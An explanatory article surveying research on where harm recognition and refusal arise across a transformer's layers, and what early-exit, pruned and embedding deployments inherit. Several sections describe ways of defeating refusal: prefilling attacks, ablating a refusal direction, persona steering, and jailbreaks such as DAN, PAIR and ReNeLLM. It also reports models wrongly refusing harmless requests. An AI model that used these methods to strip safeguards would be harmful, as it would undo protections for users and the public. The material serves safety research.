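# Where safety sits in a transformer's layers, and what deployments read from them

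## How a transformer builds an answer layer by layer, and what deployments read from it

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each adjusting the numbers it receives from the layer below. Developers of chat models also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Researchers who trace this behaviour through the layers mostly find that information about whether a request is harmful appears early and that the signals that lead to a refusal appear later. This order matters because many products don't use the output of the full stack. Some stop partway to save computing time, some delete layers, and some pass the numbers from inside the model to an image generator, a search index or a small classifier. How much of the model's safety training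 such a product inherits depends partly on which layer it reads.

### From tokens to the next word

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. Every layer then updates this vector, which researchers call the hidden state. They call its path through the layers the residual stream. Current models have from 12 to more than 100 layers, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126.

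Each layer does two things in order. An attention step scores how relevant the other tokens are to the present one and adds in a weighted mix of what they carry. A feed-forward step, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms each token's vector on its own. In a chat model attention only looks backwards, so a token's state never draws on the tokens that follow it. Write hₖ for a token's hidden state after layer k, aₖ for the attention update and mₖ for the MLP update:

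hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

The attention step computes aₖ from the states hₖ₋₁ of this token and all earlier ones, and the MLP computes mₖ from hₖ₋₁ + aₖ. (The formula omits a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) A layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, therefore unroll the equation into one long sum:

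hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's state by the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, either the most likely one or one sampled from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

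### Training and refusal

The weights in the attention and MLP steps are learned in training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than following or refusing instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it first on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then on human judgements of which response is better (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Safety post-training is the part that deals with harmful requests. This kind of fine-tuning updates all the weights and doesn't assign refusal to a particular layer, so researchers have to run experiments to find where it ends up.

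Safety training has traditionally produced hard refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from them. OpenAI's refusal-trained model o3 gave full details on igniting a pyrotechnic material when the question used neutral technical wording, but refused a blunter request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI rewarded each answer with the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, while a cautious, general answer can still get a substantial one. This complicates measurement because experiments on layers often detect refusal by searching for stock phrases, so a vague but safe answer counts as a failure to refuse.

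### What a given layer can contain

Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, the hidden state at layer k depends only on layers up to k for a fixed sequence of tokens. Later layers cannot change it, and neither can training that alters only those layers.

Suppose someone records the layer 16 states of a 32-layer chat model on a harmful prompt, then retrains only layers 17 to 32 until the model refuses everything, or until it refuses nothing. The same prompt will still produce exactly the same states at layer 16. This holds even with attention, because attention at layer k reads the other tokens' states after layer k−1, and those states don't depend on later layers either.

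However, the rule holds only while the sequence stays fixed, as it does when the model is reading a prompt. During an answer, the last layer's output determines each new token, which then enters the first layer. Late layers can therefore influence early ones through the text the model generates.

The rule also protects a state only from changes in later layers. Ordinary post-training adjusts early weights too, so the layer-16 state of a chat model may well differ from that of its base model. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) shows more generally that a frozen computation stays fixed, for fixed outside inputs, if no path leads into it from weights still in training. If such a path exists, the computation's result can change even though its weights are frozen, because its inputs can change. In looped models, which run the same block of layers several times, the state after two loops does not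 depend on what the third loop computes. But the loops share weights, so training cannot change the third loop without changing the second.

So if late layers write the refusal, a product that reads the middle layers does not get it. The rule does not settle whether the middle layers contain information about harm, and this has to be measured.

### Tools for reading a hidden state

The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states labelled, for example, "harmful" or "harmless". A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUC measures how well the probe ranks prompts but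 not where to put the cut-off, so a probe with an excellent AUC can still raise too many false alarms in use. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control with random labels. If a probe does nearly as well on those, its score reflects its own flexibility and is little evidence about the model.

Even when a probe reads information accurately from a model's hidden states, the model may not use that information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this in models trained on balanced brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth even on sequences unlike the training data, yet deleting that information had almost no effect on behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a mismatch in both directions in image models that count objects. At the final layer, probes read the count well from the tokens for the objects,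 but swapping in states from another image no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, a swap changed the prediction even though probes recovered little of the count.

Removal experiments like these are the standard check on a probe, but if behaviour survives the removal, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. How much this matters depends on the probe's purpose. An alarm needs only readable information, while predicting that the model itself will refuse requires more. Barez and colleagues cite a linear probe that detected a deliberately planted hidden behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, without any account of how the behaviour worked.

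A different tool, the logit lens, turns an intermediate state into words. Researchers apply the unembedding matrix to the state at, say, layer 10, as though that layer were the last, and look at which tokens score highest. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure refusal. It subtracts the combined score of a set of compliance words from that of a set of refusal words, and tracks how the difference changes with each attention and MLP update. To compare models of different sizes, it uses relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers.

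The lens can fail because middle layers often don't store information in the format the output matrix needs. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the model GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer. But the translation is trained to match the model's final output, so it can hide the intermediate steps. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, estimates how strongly a state will push the output towards each word. Barez and colleagues report that it works best between roughly 38% and 92% of the way up Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gives mostly noise below that range. So if a lens shows no refusal words at an early layer, that is only weak evidence that nothing related to refusal is there.

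Probes and lenses only read from a model, so researchers use directions to change it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer and each template token after the instruction, they averaged the hidden states of each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Of the resulting difference-of-means vectors, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts.

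They then added the vector r to the states at its own layer (h + r), which made models refuse harmless requests; one declined to list the health benefits of yoga. They also tried removing the direction by subtracting from every state, at every layer, the part that points along r. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). This stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. The result held across 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

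This is causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot provide. It does not show that the direction accounts for all of refusal, and Barez and colleagues caution that other structures may have the same effect. In a working chat model, the harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses, so the difference between the two averages can mix a signal for harm with a signal for refusal. Separating these signals requires prompts where harm and refusal do not coincide, such as harmful requests that the model answers.

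### Where deployments read

The readout point is the layer or loop whose output a deployment actually uses. The main kinds differ in what can reach the user.

| Readout point | What the deployment takes | What it can contain | What it cannot contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | Tokens chosen after the last layer | A refusal, with contributions from every layer | Hidden information that never affected the words |
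| Early exit | Tokens chosen at an intermediate layer | Whatever the layers up to the exit wrote | Updates from layers above the exit |
| Pruned stack | Tokens from a model with whole layers deleted | Updates from the remaining layers, computed on altered inputs above the first gap | Updates from the deleted layers |
| Fewer loops | Tokens chosen after fewer repetitions of the block | Whatever the completed loops wrote | What further loops would have added |
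| Hidden states passed to another model | A vector for each token | Information about the request, up to the deepest layer read | A refusal in words; updates from higher layers |
| Pooled embedding | One vector for a whole text | A compressed version of the token states | A refusal in words; detail lost in the pooling |
| Probe score | One number | Evidence about the property the probe learned | A refusal; updates from layers above the probe |

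Early exit resembles a practical use of the logit lens, although developers often train the model or add parts so that the intermediate layers produce usable text. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) describes systems that choose the exit separately for each token, for instance by the model's confidence in its prediction, and others that skip individual layers and continue with later ones. Attention at each layer uses stored entries for earlier tokens, but a token that skips a layer leaves no entry there. Li and Harris therefore run the small part of each skipped layer that produces these entries. Pruning removes the same layers for every token, and the two compressed models in their comparison keep 24 of the original 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

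Image generators and search systems read a model differently. The image generator in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) uses a chat model, Qwen2.5-VL, to extract features from the user's prompt. *GRAN-TED* (2025) reports that many image generators use the states of a single deep layer, while newer work averages the normalised states of all layers. Search systems need one vector per document, so they compute a weighted average of the token states or keep the state of a single token. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that these states often come from the last layer.

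The effect of a safety update depends on how a deployment uses the model's output as well as which layer it reads. A last-layer embedding includes every update the layers made, including any that would have made "I'm sorry" the most likely next word. But the search system doesn't generate a next word from it. At most, the update remains as a small shift in the vector, and it blocks nothing unless someone has built the receiving system to act on it.

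### Depth in layers and depth in the response

In this literature, "depth" can also mean how far into the response a token comes, which is easy to confuse with depth in layers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the phrase "shallow safety alignment" in this sense in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared chat models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that the predictions differed mostly over the first few tokens.

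Their simplest experiment used base models with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When they forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. When they instead started a safety-trained model's answer with a few words of a harmful one, an attack known as prefilling, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because people who write training examples rarely write one that begins to help with a crime and then breaks off. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the effect mathematically from the way training signals fade at later positions, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow in this sense.

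"Depth" can refer to layers or to token positions, which can be pictured as a grid with layers running upwards and token positions running to the right. Weng and colleagues find that refusal is written most strongly in the late layers and at the very start of the answer, so it is deep in layers but shallow in token position. Paper titles use both senses: *SafeDepth* is about layers, whereas *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) uses "generation depth" to mean the number of tokens the assistant has produced so far.

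Zhang and colleagues also show that a model's layers can still carry information about harmfulness at a point in the response where the model has mostly stopped refusing. A prefill of 25 tokens cut refusal from nearly 100% to below 10% in many models. But when the researchers inserted the template tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, a linear probe on the hidden states of those tokens separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy.

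Developers can train a model to stay safe later in its response. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100, compared with a standard method. An image generator or search index that reads the model's states for a prompt doesn't use a response, so it can benefit only if the training also changed the layers it reads.

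## Recognising harm and producing a refusal: activations traced through many models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that could switch refusal on and off in 13 chat models. They called it the refusal direction, but wrote that it might equally stand for "harm" or "danger", because their experiments showed how it affects behaviour but left its meaning unclear. They also discarded every candidate direction from the last 20% of layers, since removing one there might only block the word "I" at the start of "I cannot". Their study therefore does not establish what the last layers contribute.

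In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied all the layers. Small classifiers could tell malicious prompts from ordinary ones using activations from the early layers, an ability the paper traces to pre-training, before any safety training. When the researchers decoded Llama-2-7B's intermediate states into words, those around layers 16 to 24 (of 32) produced positive words for ordinary prompts and negative words for malicious ones. The refusal phrases appeared in later layers.

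Arditi and colleagues found their single direction by reading states at the fixed template tokens between the user's request and the start of the answer. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) also read the states at the last token of the request and found a different direction there. States at that token grouped by whether the request was harmful, while states at the template token grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The two groupings differ, for example, when a model answers a harmful request. Adding the harmfulness direction made models judge harmless requests to be harmful, whereas adding the refusal direction mostly produced refusals without changing that judgement.

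### Scoring what each update adds

Weng and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that produce each signal. They used 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a base model and the chat model made from it. The prompts were 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests with closely matched sentence structure, so that a classifier couldn't tell them apart by length or style. They recorded the chat models' activations at the last token before the answer and the base models' activations at the last token of the input.

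They score each layer's updates as well as the resulting states. For recognition, they train linear probes on the attention updates and on the MLP updates, using 70 pairs of prompts for training and 30 for testing. They also compare a probe's AUC on the whole state just before and just after an update. The two measures can disagree because an update can contain a lot of information about harm but add nothing new if the state already contained it.

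For refusal, they apply the logit lens to a state h, which gives every word w a logit z(w). The Refusal Evidence Score compares two fixed lists of words:

RES(h) = log Σ exp(z(r)) − log Σ exp(z(c))

r runs over eight refusal words, including "I", "sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and c runs over eight compliance words, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". The softmax would divide every exp(z) by the same total, which cancels in the subtraction. RES is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of the refusal words' probability to the compliance words' probability. Zero means the two lists are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

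The Refusal Writing Score of an update is the change in RES when the layer adds it. In the notation of the previous section:

RWS(aₖ) = RES(hₖ₋₁ + aₖ) − RES(hₖ₋₁)

RWS(mₖ) = RES(hₖ) − RES(hₖ₋₁ + aₖ)

Suppose each list has only two words. Before an MLP update, a harmful prompt gives "I" and "sorry" logits of 1 and 0, and "Sure" and "Here" logits of 2 and 1:

RES = log(e¹ + e⁰) − log(e² + e¹) = 1.31 − 2.31 = −1

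After the update, the refusal words have logits of 3 and 2, and the compliance words 1 and 0:

RES = log(e³ + e²) − log(e¹ + e⁰) = 3.31 − 1.31 = 2

The MLP's writing score is 2 − (−1) = 3. The refusal words go from about 0.4 times as likely as the compliance words to 7.4 times as likely. If the same MLP raises RES by 0.5 on a harmless prompt, the gap between the two prompts is 2.5. Weng and colleagues use this gap, averaged over all the prompts, because an MLP that pushed every prompt towards refusal by the same amount wouldn't be responding to harm.

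Finally, they add up the gaps across layers. If a four-layer model has MLP gaps of 1, −1, 2 and 5, its net writing is 7. The positive gaps add up to 8, and the last layer, which is the last quarter of the network, accounts for 5 of that, or 62.5%.

### Early recognition, late writing

In all 36 models, probes did better on average across layers on attention updates than on MLP updates, and the gap was largest in the early layers. Early attention updates also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the state as a whole. MLP updates left the separation about the same or slightly worse.

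Part of this follows from the architecture. In a chat model, the last token before the answer belongs to the template, so its starting vector is the same for every prompt. Only attention moves information between tokens, so it must bring in the first information about the request. The MLPs could have sharpened the distinction afterwards but mostly didn't, which is the more informative finding.

Base models already carried the harm information, and probe scores did not rise systematically after post-training. Refusal writing did change, with net MLP writing increasing in all 18 base-chat pairs and net attention writing increasing in 12. The MLPs' contributions also cancelled each other less, as the negative gaps were 78% of the positive ones in base models but 32% in chat models.

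Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement with 16 pairs of random word lists to check that the MLPs weren't simply making larger changes to all words. The MLPs' positive writing towards refusal was 1.10 times the typical figure for random lists in base models and 4.20 times in chat models.

The writing also moved towards the end of the network. The last quarter supplied 23.01% of positive MLP writing in the median base model, about what an even spread would give, and 63.86% in the median chat model. If the chat figure holds for a particular product, an early exit three-quarters of the way through the network would miss most of the refusal writing but keep most of the recognition.

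Six of the Qwen models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so activations could be measured at different points in the text as well as at different layers. Harm remained readable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. MLP refusal writing stayed weak 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer, where a refusal would have to begin. With reasoning switched off, the median at the same place was 13.94. By this measure, the models evidently don't build up a refusal as they reason.

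### How far the depth figure can be trusted

The rise from 23% to 64% comes from comparing base models reading plain requests with chat models reading requests inside a chat template, so it mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format. As a control, Weng and colleagues gave both models in each of six pairs the same plain text, ending in "Assistant response:".

| Pair | Net MLP refusal writing, base → chat | Share in the last quarter, base → chat | Relative depth of the peak in the chat model |
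|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% | 0.89 |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% | 0.62 |

Post-training strengthened refusal writing in every pair, but the share in the last quarter of the layers rose in only two. The late concentration therefore seems to depend on the chat template as well as the training, and it is not a fixed property of the weights. This makes it harder to predict what a shortened model will do, particularly if the product gives it text in another format.

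The word lists are another weak point. Weng and colleagues tried three alternatives on three chat models: a list with the single refusal word "I", and two lists drawn from words that separated each model's refusals from its other answers. The main pattern held. Net MLP writing rose from base to chat model in all 12 combinations of model and list, and the final layer made the largest single contribution in 11 of them. Net MLP writing also exceeded attention writing in 11, the exception being Qwen3-8B with the longer of the two drawn lists, where attention writing was slightly higher (7.73 to 7.16).

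That longer list includes some odd compliance words for Qwen3-8B, such as "sentence", "five" and "three", which presumably reflect the harmless prompts more than willingness to help. Every list relies on the opening words of a refusal, so it misses safe answers that don't begin with one.

The logit lens may also miss some of the refusal writing in the early and middle layers. It does detect some, since it showed peaks around 60% of the way up in three of the six chat models above.

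### Does the harm signal cause the refusal writing?

To test the link between recognising harm and refusing, Weng and colleagues ran a harmless prompt but replaced the attention updates in a few layers with those from a matching harmful prompt. This raised the final RES by T. They then repeated the swap while setting the MLP updates in some later layers back to their values from the unmodified run. If the harm signal produces refusal through those MLPs, much of the rise should disappear. The fraction blocked is B/T, where B is the part of the rise that disappears.

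It was 64% in Llama-3.1-8B, 65% in Qwen3-8B and 82% in Gemma-4-12B, but only 19% in Qwen3.5-9B. The answers changed accordingly. Gemma-4-12B refused 14 of 100 harmless requests without intervention, 58 with attention updates swapped in from harmful requests, and 16 once the researchers had also restored the MLPs. Qwen3.5-9B refused 29 both before and after the swap. The swap also had little effect on the answers of any model that had reasoned first, perhaps because the written reasoning had already determined them.

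Restoring attention updates at the same later layers blocked much less of the effect than restoring MLP updates, and in two of three models it made the effect larger. This supports the claim about MLPs in general, but the evidence for particular layers is weaker. In Gemma-4-12B, restoring updates from randomly chosen later-layer MLPs blocked 74% of the effect, close to the 82% for the selected ones.

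In Qwen3-8B the choice of layers mattered more, and the result complicates the account of late writing. The selected MLPs, in layers 21 to 23 of 36, blocked 65% of the effect. The randomly chosen ones, in layers 32, 33 and 35 (counting from zero, so 35 is the last), blocked only 30%. An earlier repair has an advantage because every later layer then works from the repaired state. Still, the result suggests that the final MLPs partly translate into words a decision made in earlier layers. In all three models with these controls, the selected layers came before the last quarter of the network, so the experiment supports the order of events but doesn't show how much depends on the final layers.

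### What a refusal depends on, and when it is settled

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asks which information about a request drives the refusal. The main experiment uses 42 pairs of matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. The model is OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developer has released checkpoints from throughout its training. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's internal state from one request into its run on the other, using 1, 3, 8 or 16 directions that separate moral from neutral text, and measured how far the refusal signal moved toward its value for the first request. A parallel test measured the same shift in the model's judgement of right and wrong.

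With 16 moral directions, moral judgement shifted by 66% of the full effect. Refusal shifted by 27% with three directions and was no higher with 16, at 24%. A single harm direction shifted refusal by 33%. So refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend on a fairly narrow harm signal, and about three-quarters of the effect on it comes from outside the moral directions. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for a related comparison of judgement with refusal includes zero. OLMo-3 also rarely refuses, declining only about 17% of requests at the worst level of a set graded by severity.

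The checkpoints support the view that post-training creates refusal, while the ability to recognise harm is already present in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson compares directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The finished model's refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, whereas the moral directions before and after post-training have a similarity of about 0.76.

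At the template token where the decision forms, MLPs supply just 38% of the push along the refusal direction in OLMo-3 and 30% in Llama-3.1-8B, and attention supplies the rest. This seems to conflict with a paper called *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. Arditi and colleagues had also found attention heads that write strongly to the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. A suffix that looked meaningless stopped the model from refusing by drawing those heads' attention away from the harmful request.

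Both 2026 studies include Llama-3.1-8B, so their results probably differ because they measure different things. Reblitz-Richardson follows an internal direction up to the middle of the network, while Weng and colleagues follow the odds of particular words to the top. Both can be right if attention brings the signal to the template token and MLPs later turn it into words.

The layer at which a refusal becomes hard to undo differs between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Reblitz-Richardson found that replacing harmful content with harmless content at layer 8, 12 or 14 lowered the refusal signal, but doing so at layer 16 had no detectable effect. Replacing harmless content with harmful content at layer 16 still raised the signal. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B, removing the harmful content at the halfway layer still lowered the refusal signal, so refusals in these models become hard to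 undo at that layer or a later one, though the experiment doesn't show how much later.

Inserting text into the written reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, could change whether it refused a request. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted a passage arguing that a request was harmful, the model refused 7 out of 7 harmless requests. A passage arguing the opposite turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance, and 5 of 10 in a repeat. The samples are tiny, but the results fit the finding that production of a refusal begins only at the start of the answer.

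Llama also differs in what its refusals depend on. At layer 12, its refusal signal followed the moral directions about as closely as its moral judgement did (85% and 79% of the full effect), and a single harm direction accounted for 59%. Qwen2.5-7B falls somewhere in between, but 19 pairs of requests were too few to place it more precisely.

### How closely the two directions agree

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer, to prepare for a training method that links them. They followed Zhao and colleagues in reading harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the template token, with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.

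In Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and least alike in layers 20 to 28. The peak comes just below the layers where Reblitz-Richardson found that refusals become hard to undo. This may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the harm signal feeds into refusal at about that depth and the two then diverge. Qwen2.5-7B has no peak in its middle layers. The cosine between its two directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rises sharply only at the last layer, 28.

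Chua and colleagues then added models from the Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma-2 families and compared all five at one selected layer each. On the prompt, the directions were most clearly separate in Llama and Gemma and most entangled in Mistral and Qwen. The Qwen result is hard to reconcile with the low cosines they report for Qwen2.5-7B, including at the layers their method selects. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is safer to conclude that families differ than to rank them.

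A low cosine between the two directions may also partly reflect position in the text, since both come from the same two sets of prompts and differ only in the token where the researchers read them. This makes it weaker evidence that harm and refusal are separate concepts. A better test uses prompts where harm and refusal do not coincide, as Zhao and colleagues did.

### What jailbreaks change

Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, offer another way to separate recognition from refusal. Weng and colleagues gave each prompt a recognition score from probes on a few attention layers and a refusal score from the output of a few MLP layers, both taken before the answer begins. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a harmful request as an innocent-looking task such as completing code, had the lowest recognition scores and the highest success rate. PAIR and AutoDAN, which search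 automatically for persuasive wording, had higher recognition scores than ReNeLLM, but their refusal scores were still low. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused scored higher on both measures than harmless requests it answered.

Chua and colleagues also found that attacks differ in how they affect the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B. The DAN role-play attack left the harmfulness signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal, while an attack that hides the request in code suppressed both. For PAIR, however, they report nearly the opposite of Weng and colleagues. The harmfulness signal turned negative and the refusal signal was active, yet the attacks succeeded. The two studies read different tokens and layers, so whether an attack is labelled a "recognition failure" may depend on which ones are read.

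With all three attacks, the harm signal returned once the model was producing the harmful answer, strongly for DAN and PAIR and moderately for the code attack. A monitor that reads the answer as it appears could therefore catch requests that looked harmless in the prompt.

Weng and colleagues built Sentinel, a system that uses their two scores to decide, before the model answers, whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness, both or neither. They tested it on eight models, using jailbreaks that had worked on each model and harmless requests that each had refused. Jailbreak success fell from 96% to 35%, and wrongful refusals fell from 89% to 56%. A fixed safety reminder stopped slightly more jailbreaks but left wrongful refusals at 85%. Averaged over three kinds of error, Sentinel's error rate was 30% with both scores, 35% with the refusal score alone and 38% with the recognition score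 alone, so each score adds information the other lacks.

### Losing a refusal in the later layers

A refusal signal halfway through the network doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse in its text. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a direction for a compliant persona by comparing a model's states under instructions to be compliant and under opposite instructions. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B reduced refusals on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. But only 42% of the outputs were real departures from refusal, and 56% were incoherent or otherwise degenerate.

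They then tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction at different layers. Adding it at layer 14, below the persona, left refusals at 2.6%. Layer 22 raised them to 42.8%, and layers 22 and 24 together raised them to 65.5%. This fits the idea that later layers can override a refusal signal from the middle of the network. The layer 14 result is uncertain, though, because one automatic judge rated 98% of those answers unsafe while another found almost nothing harmful in them.

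Zhong and Li put most weight on experiments that add the persona direction at layer 20 and remove it at various layers. Removing it at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, but this merely undoes the intervention. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect, as expected, because it had not yet been added. The real test is removal above layer 20, which shows whether refusals can still be recovered in later layers. Removal at layer 22 brought refusals back to 85.9% and removal at layer 24 to 49.8%, whereas removing a random direction at layer 22 left them at 1.6%.

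In Qwen2.5-7B the persona had a smaller effect. Refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%, and removal at layer 22 raised them to 75.7%.

These results don't contradict the finding that Llama's refusals are hard to undo from layer 16. That experiment changed the evidence about the request, while Zhong and Li shifted the activations with an artificial vector strong enough to make much of the output incoherent. The content of the request may already have had its effect by layer 16, but later layers still have to turn the result into words, and a disturbance there can prevent that.

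## Which layers' weights carry refusal: transplant and freezing experiments

The experiments described so far trace signals through a finished model. They show where information about harm becomes readable and which layers make refusal words more likely, but not which weights safety training had to change to produce these effects. A layer's output depends on its input as well as its weights. If training changes what an earlier layer passes on, a late layer can start to make refusal words more likely even if its own weights have barely changed.

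Suppose a middle layer computes s = w × x, where x is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and stores s in a part of the hidden state that the unembedding matrix ignores. A late layer reads s and adds 5 × s to the logit of "sorry". Safety training changes w from 0 to 1 but does not change the factor of 5. The logit lens attributes the refusal entirely to the late layer, because the logit of "sorry" rises by 5 there. But copying the trained middle layer into the untrained model makes it refuse, while copying the trained late layer changes nothing.

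Researchers test for this in real models by copying weights from a safety-trained model into one without that training, or by freezing some weights while they fine-tune the rest.

### Copying weights into an unaligned model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, transplanted weights from a safety-trained donor model into a recipient in two pairs of models. In the 28-layer Qwen pair, the donor is RealSafe-R1-7B, which was safety-trained on about 15,000 examples, and the recipient is the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In the 32-layer Llama pair, the donor is saferlhf_ultra_sft, which started from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the recipient is Llama-3.1-8B. If that recipient is the base model, as its name suggests, the transplanted weights carry ordinary instruction training as well as safety training.

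The researchers kept up to 30 prompts from each of three benchmarks of harmful prompts (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench), choosing ones that the donor refused and the recipient answered. They checked the hybrid models' answers by hand and counted explicit refusals. A count near 0 means the transplant did nothing, and 30 means it restored all the refusals. They also ran a larger check on the Qwen pair only, with 100 prompts selected the same way.

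| Weights copied from the donor | Qwen pair, refusals out of 30 (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest, AdvBench) | Qwen pair, refusals out of 100 | Llama pair, refusals out of 30 (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 8 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 61 | 21, 4, 17 |
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 8 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
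| First half | 8, 11, 10 | 24 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half | 9, 11, 18 | 44 | 0, 2, 0 |

The MLP weights recovered at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights on every benchmark, and more than seven times as many in the larger check. We would expect this if base models already recognise harm, because safety training could then leave the way attention moves that information mostly unchanged. But the difference also partly reflects size, since the MLPs hold about four times as many weights as attention in Llama-3.1-8B and about seven times as many in the Qwen models. The result therefore doesn't show that a typical MLP weight matters more than a typical attention weight.

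Transplanting the donor's MLP weights also transferred over-caution. In the larger check, the hybrid with the donor's MLPs refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts that Zong and colleagues had selected to expose wrongful refusals, while the hybrid with the donor's attention weights refused 2.

The half of the network that recovered more refusals differed between the two pairs. In the Llama pair, the first half recovered far more than the second on two benchmarks and tied with it on the third. In the Qwen pair, the second half recovered at least as many as the first on every benchmark and many more in the larger check.

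### The case for layers 8 to 11

To locate the effect more precisely, Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and ran a greedy search. Starting with the recipient model, they tried each donor block, kept the one that produced the most refusals, and repeated the process with the remaining blocks. They broke ties by choosing the block that produced more answers that were safe without being explicit refusals. They ran the search on three benchmarks for each pair, and all six searches selected layers 8 to 11 first (counting from zero). These layers are about 30 to 40% of the way up the Qwen models and 25 to 35% up the Llama models.

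The choice of layers 8 to 11 agreed in all six cases, but the block never led the runner-up by more than one prompt out of 30. On SGXSTest it tied with four others in the Qwen pair and with all seven others in the Llama pair, where no single block produced any refusals. Layers 8 to 11 alone recovered 7, 3 and 10 refusals in the Qwen pair but only 2, 0 and 1 in the Llama pair. In the larger check the block came first again, with 13 refusals out of 100, followed by layers 20 to 23 with 11. It may be the best single block to start with, but most of the refusals depend on other weights too.

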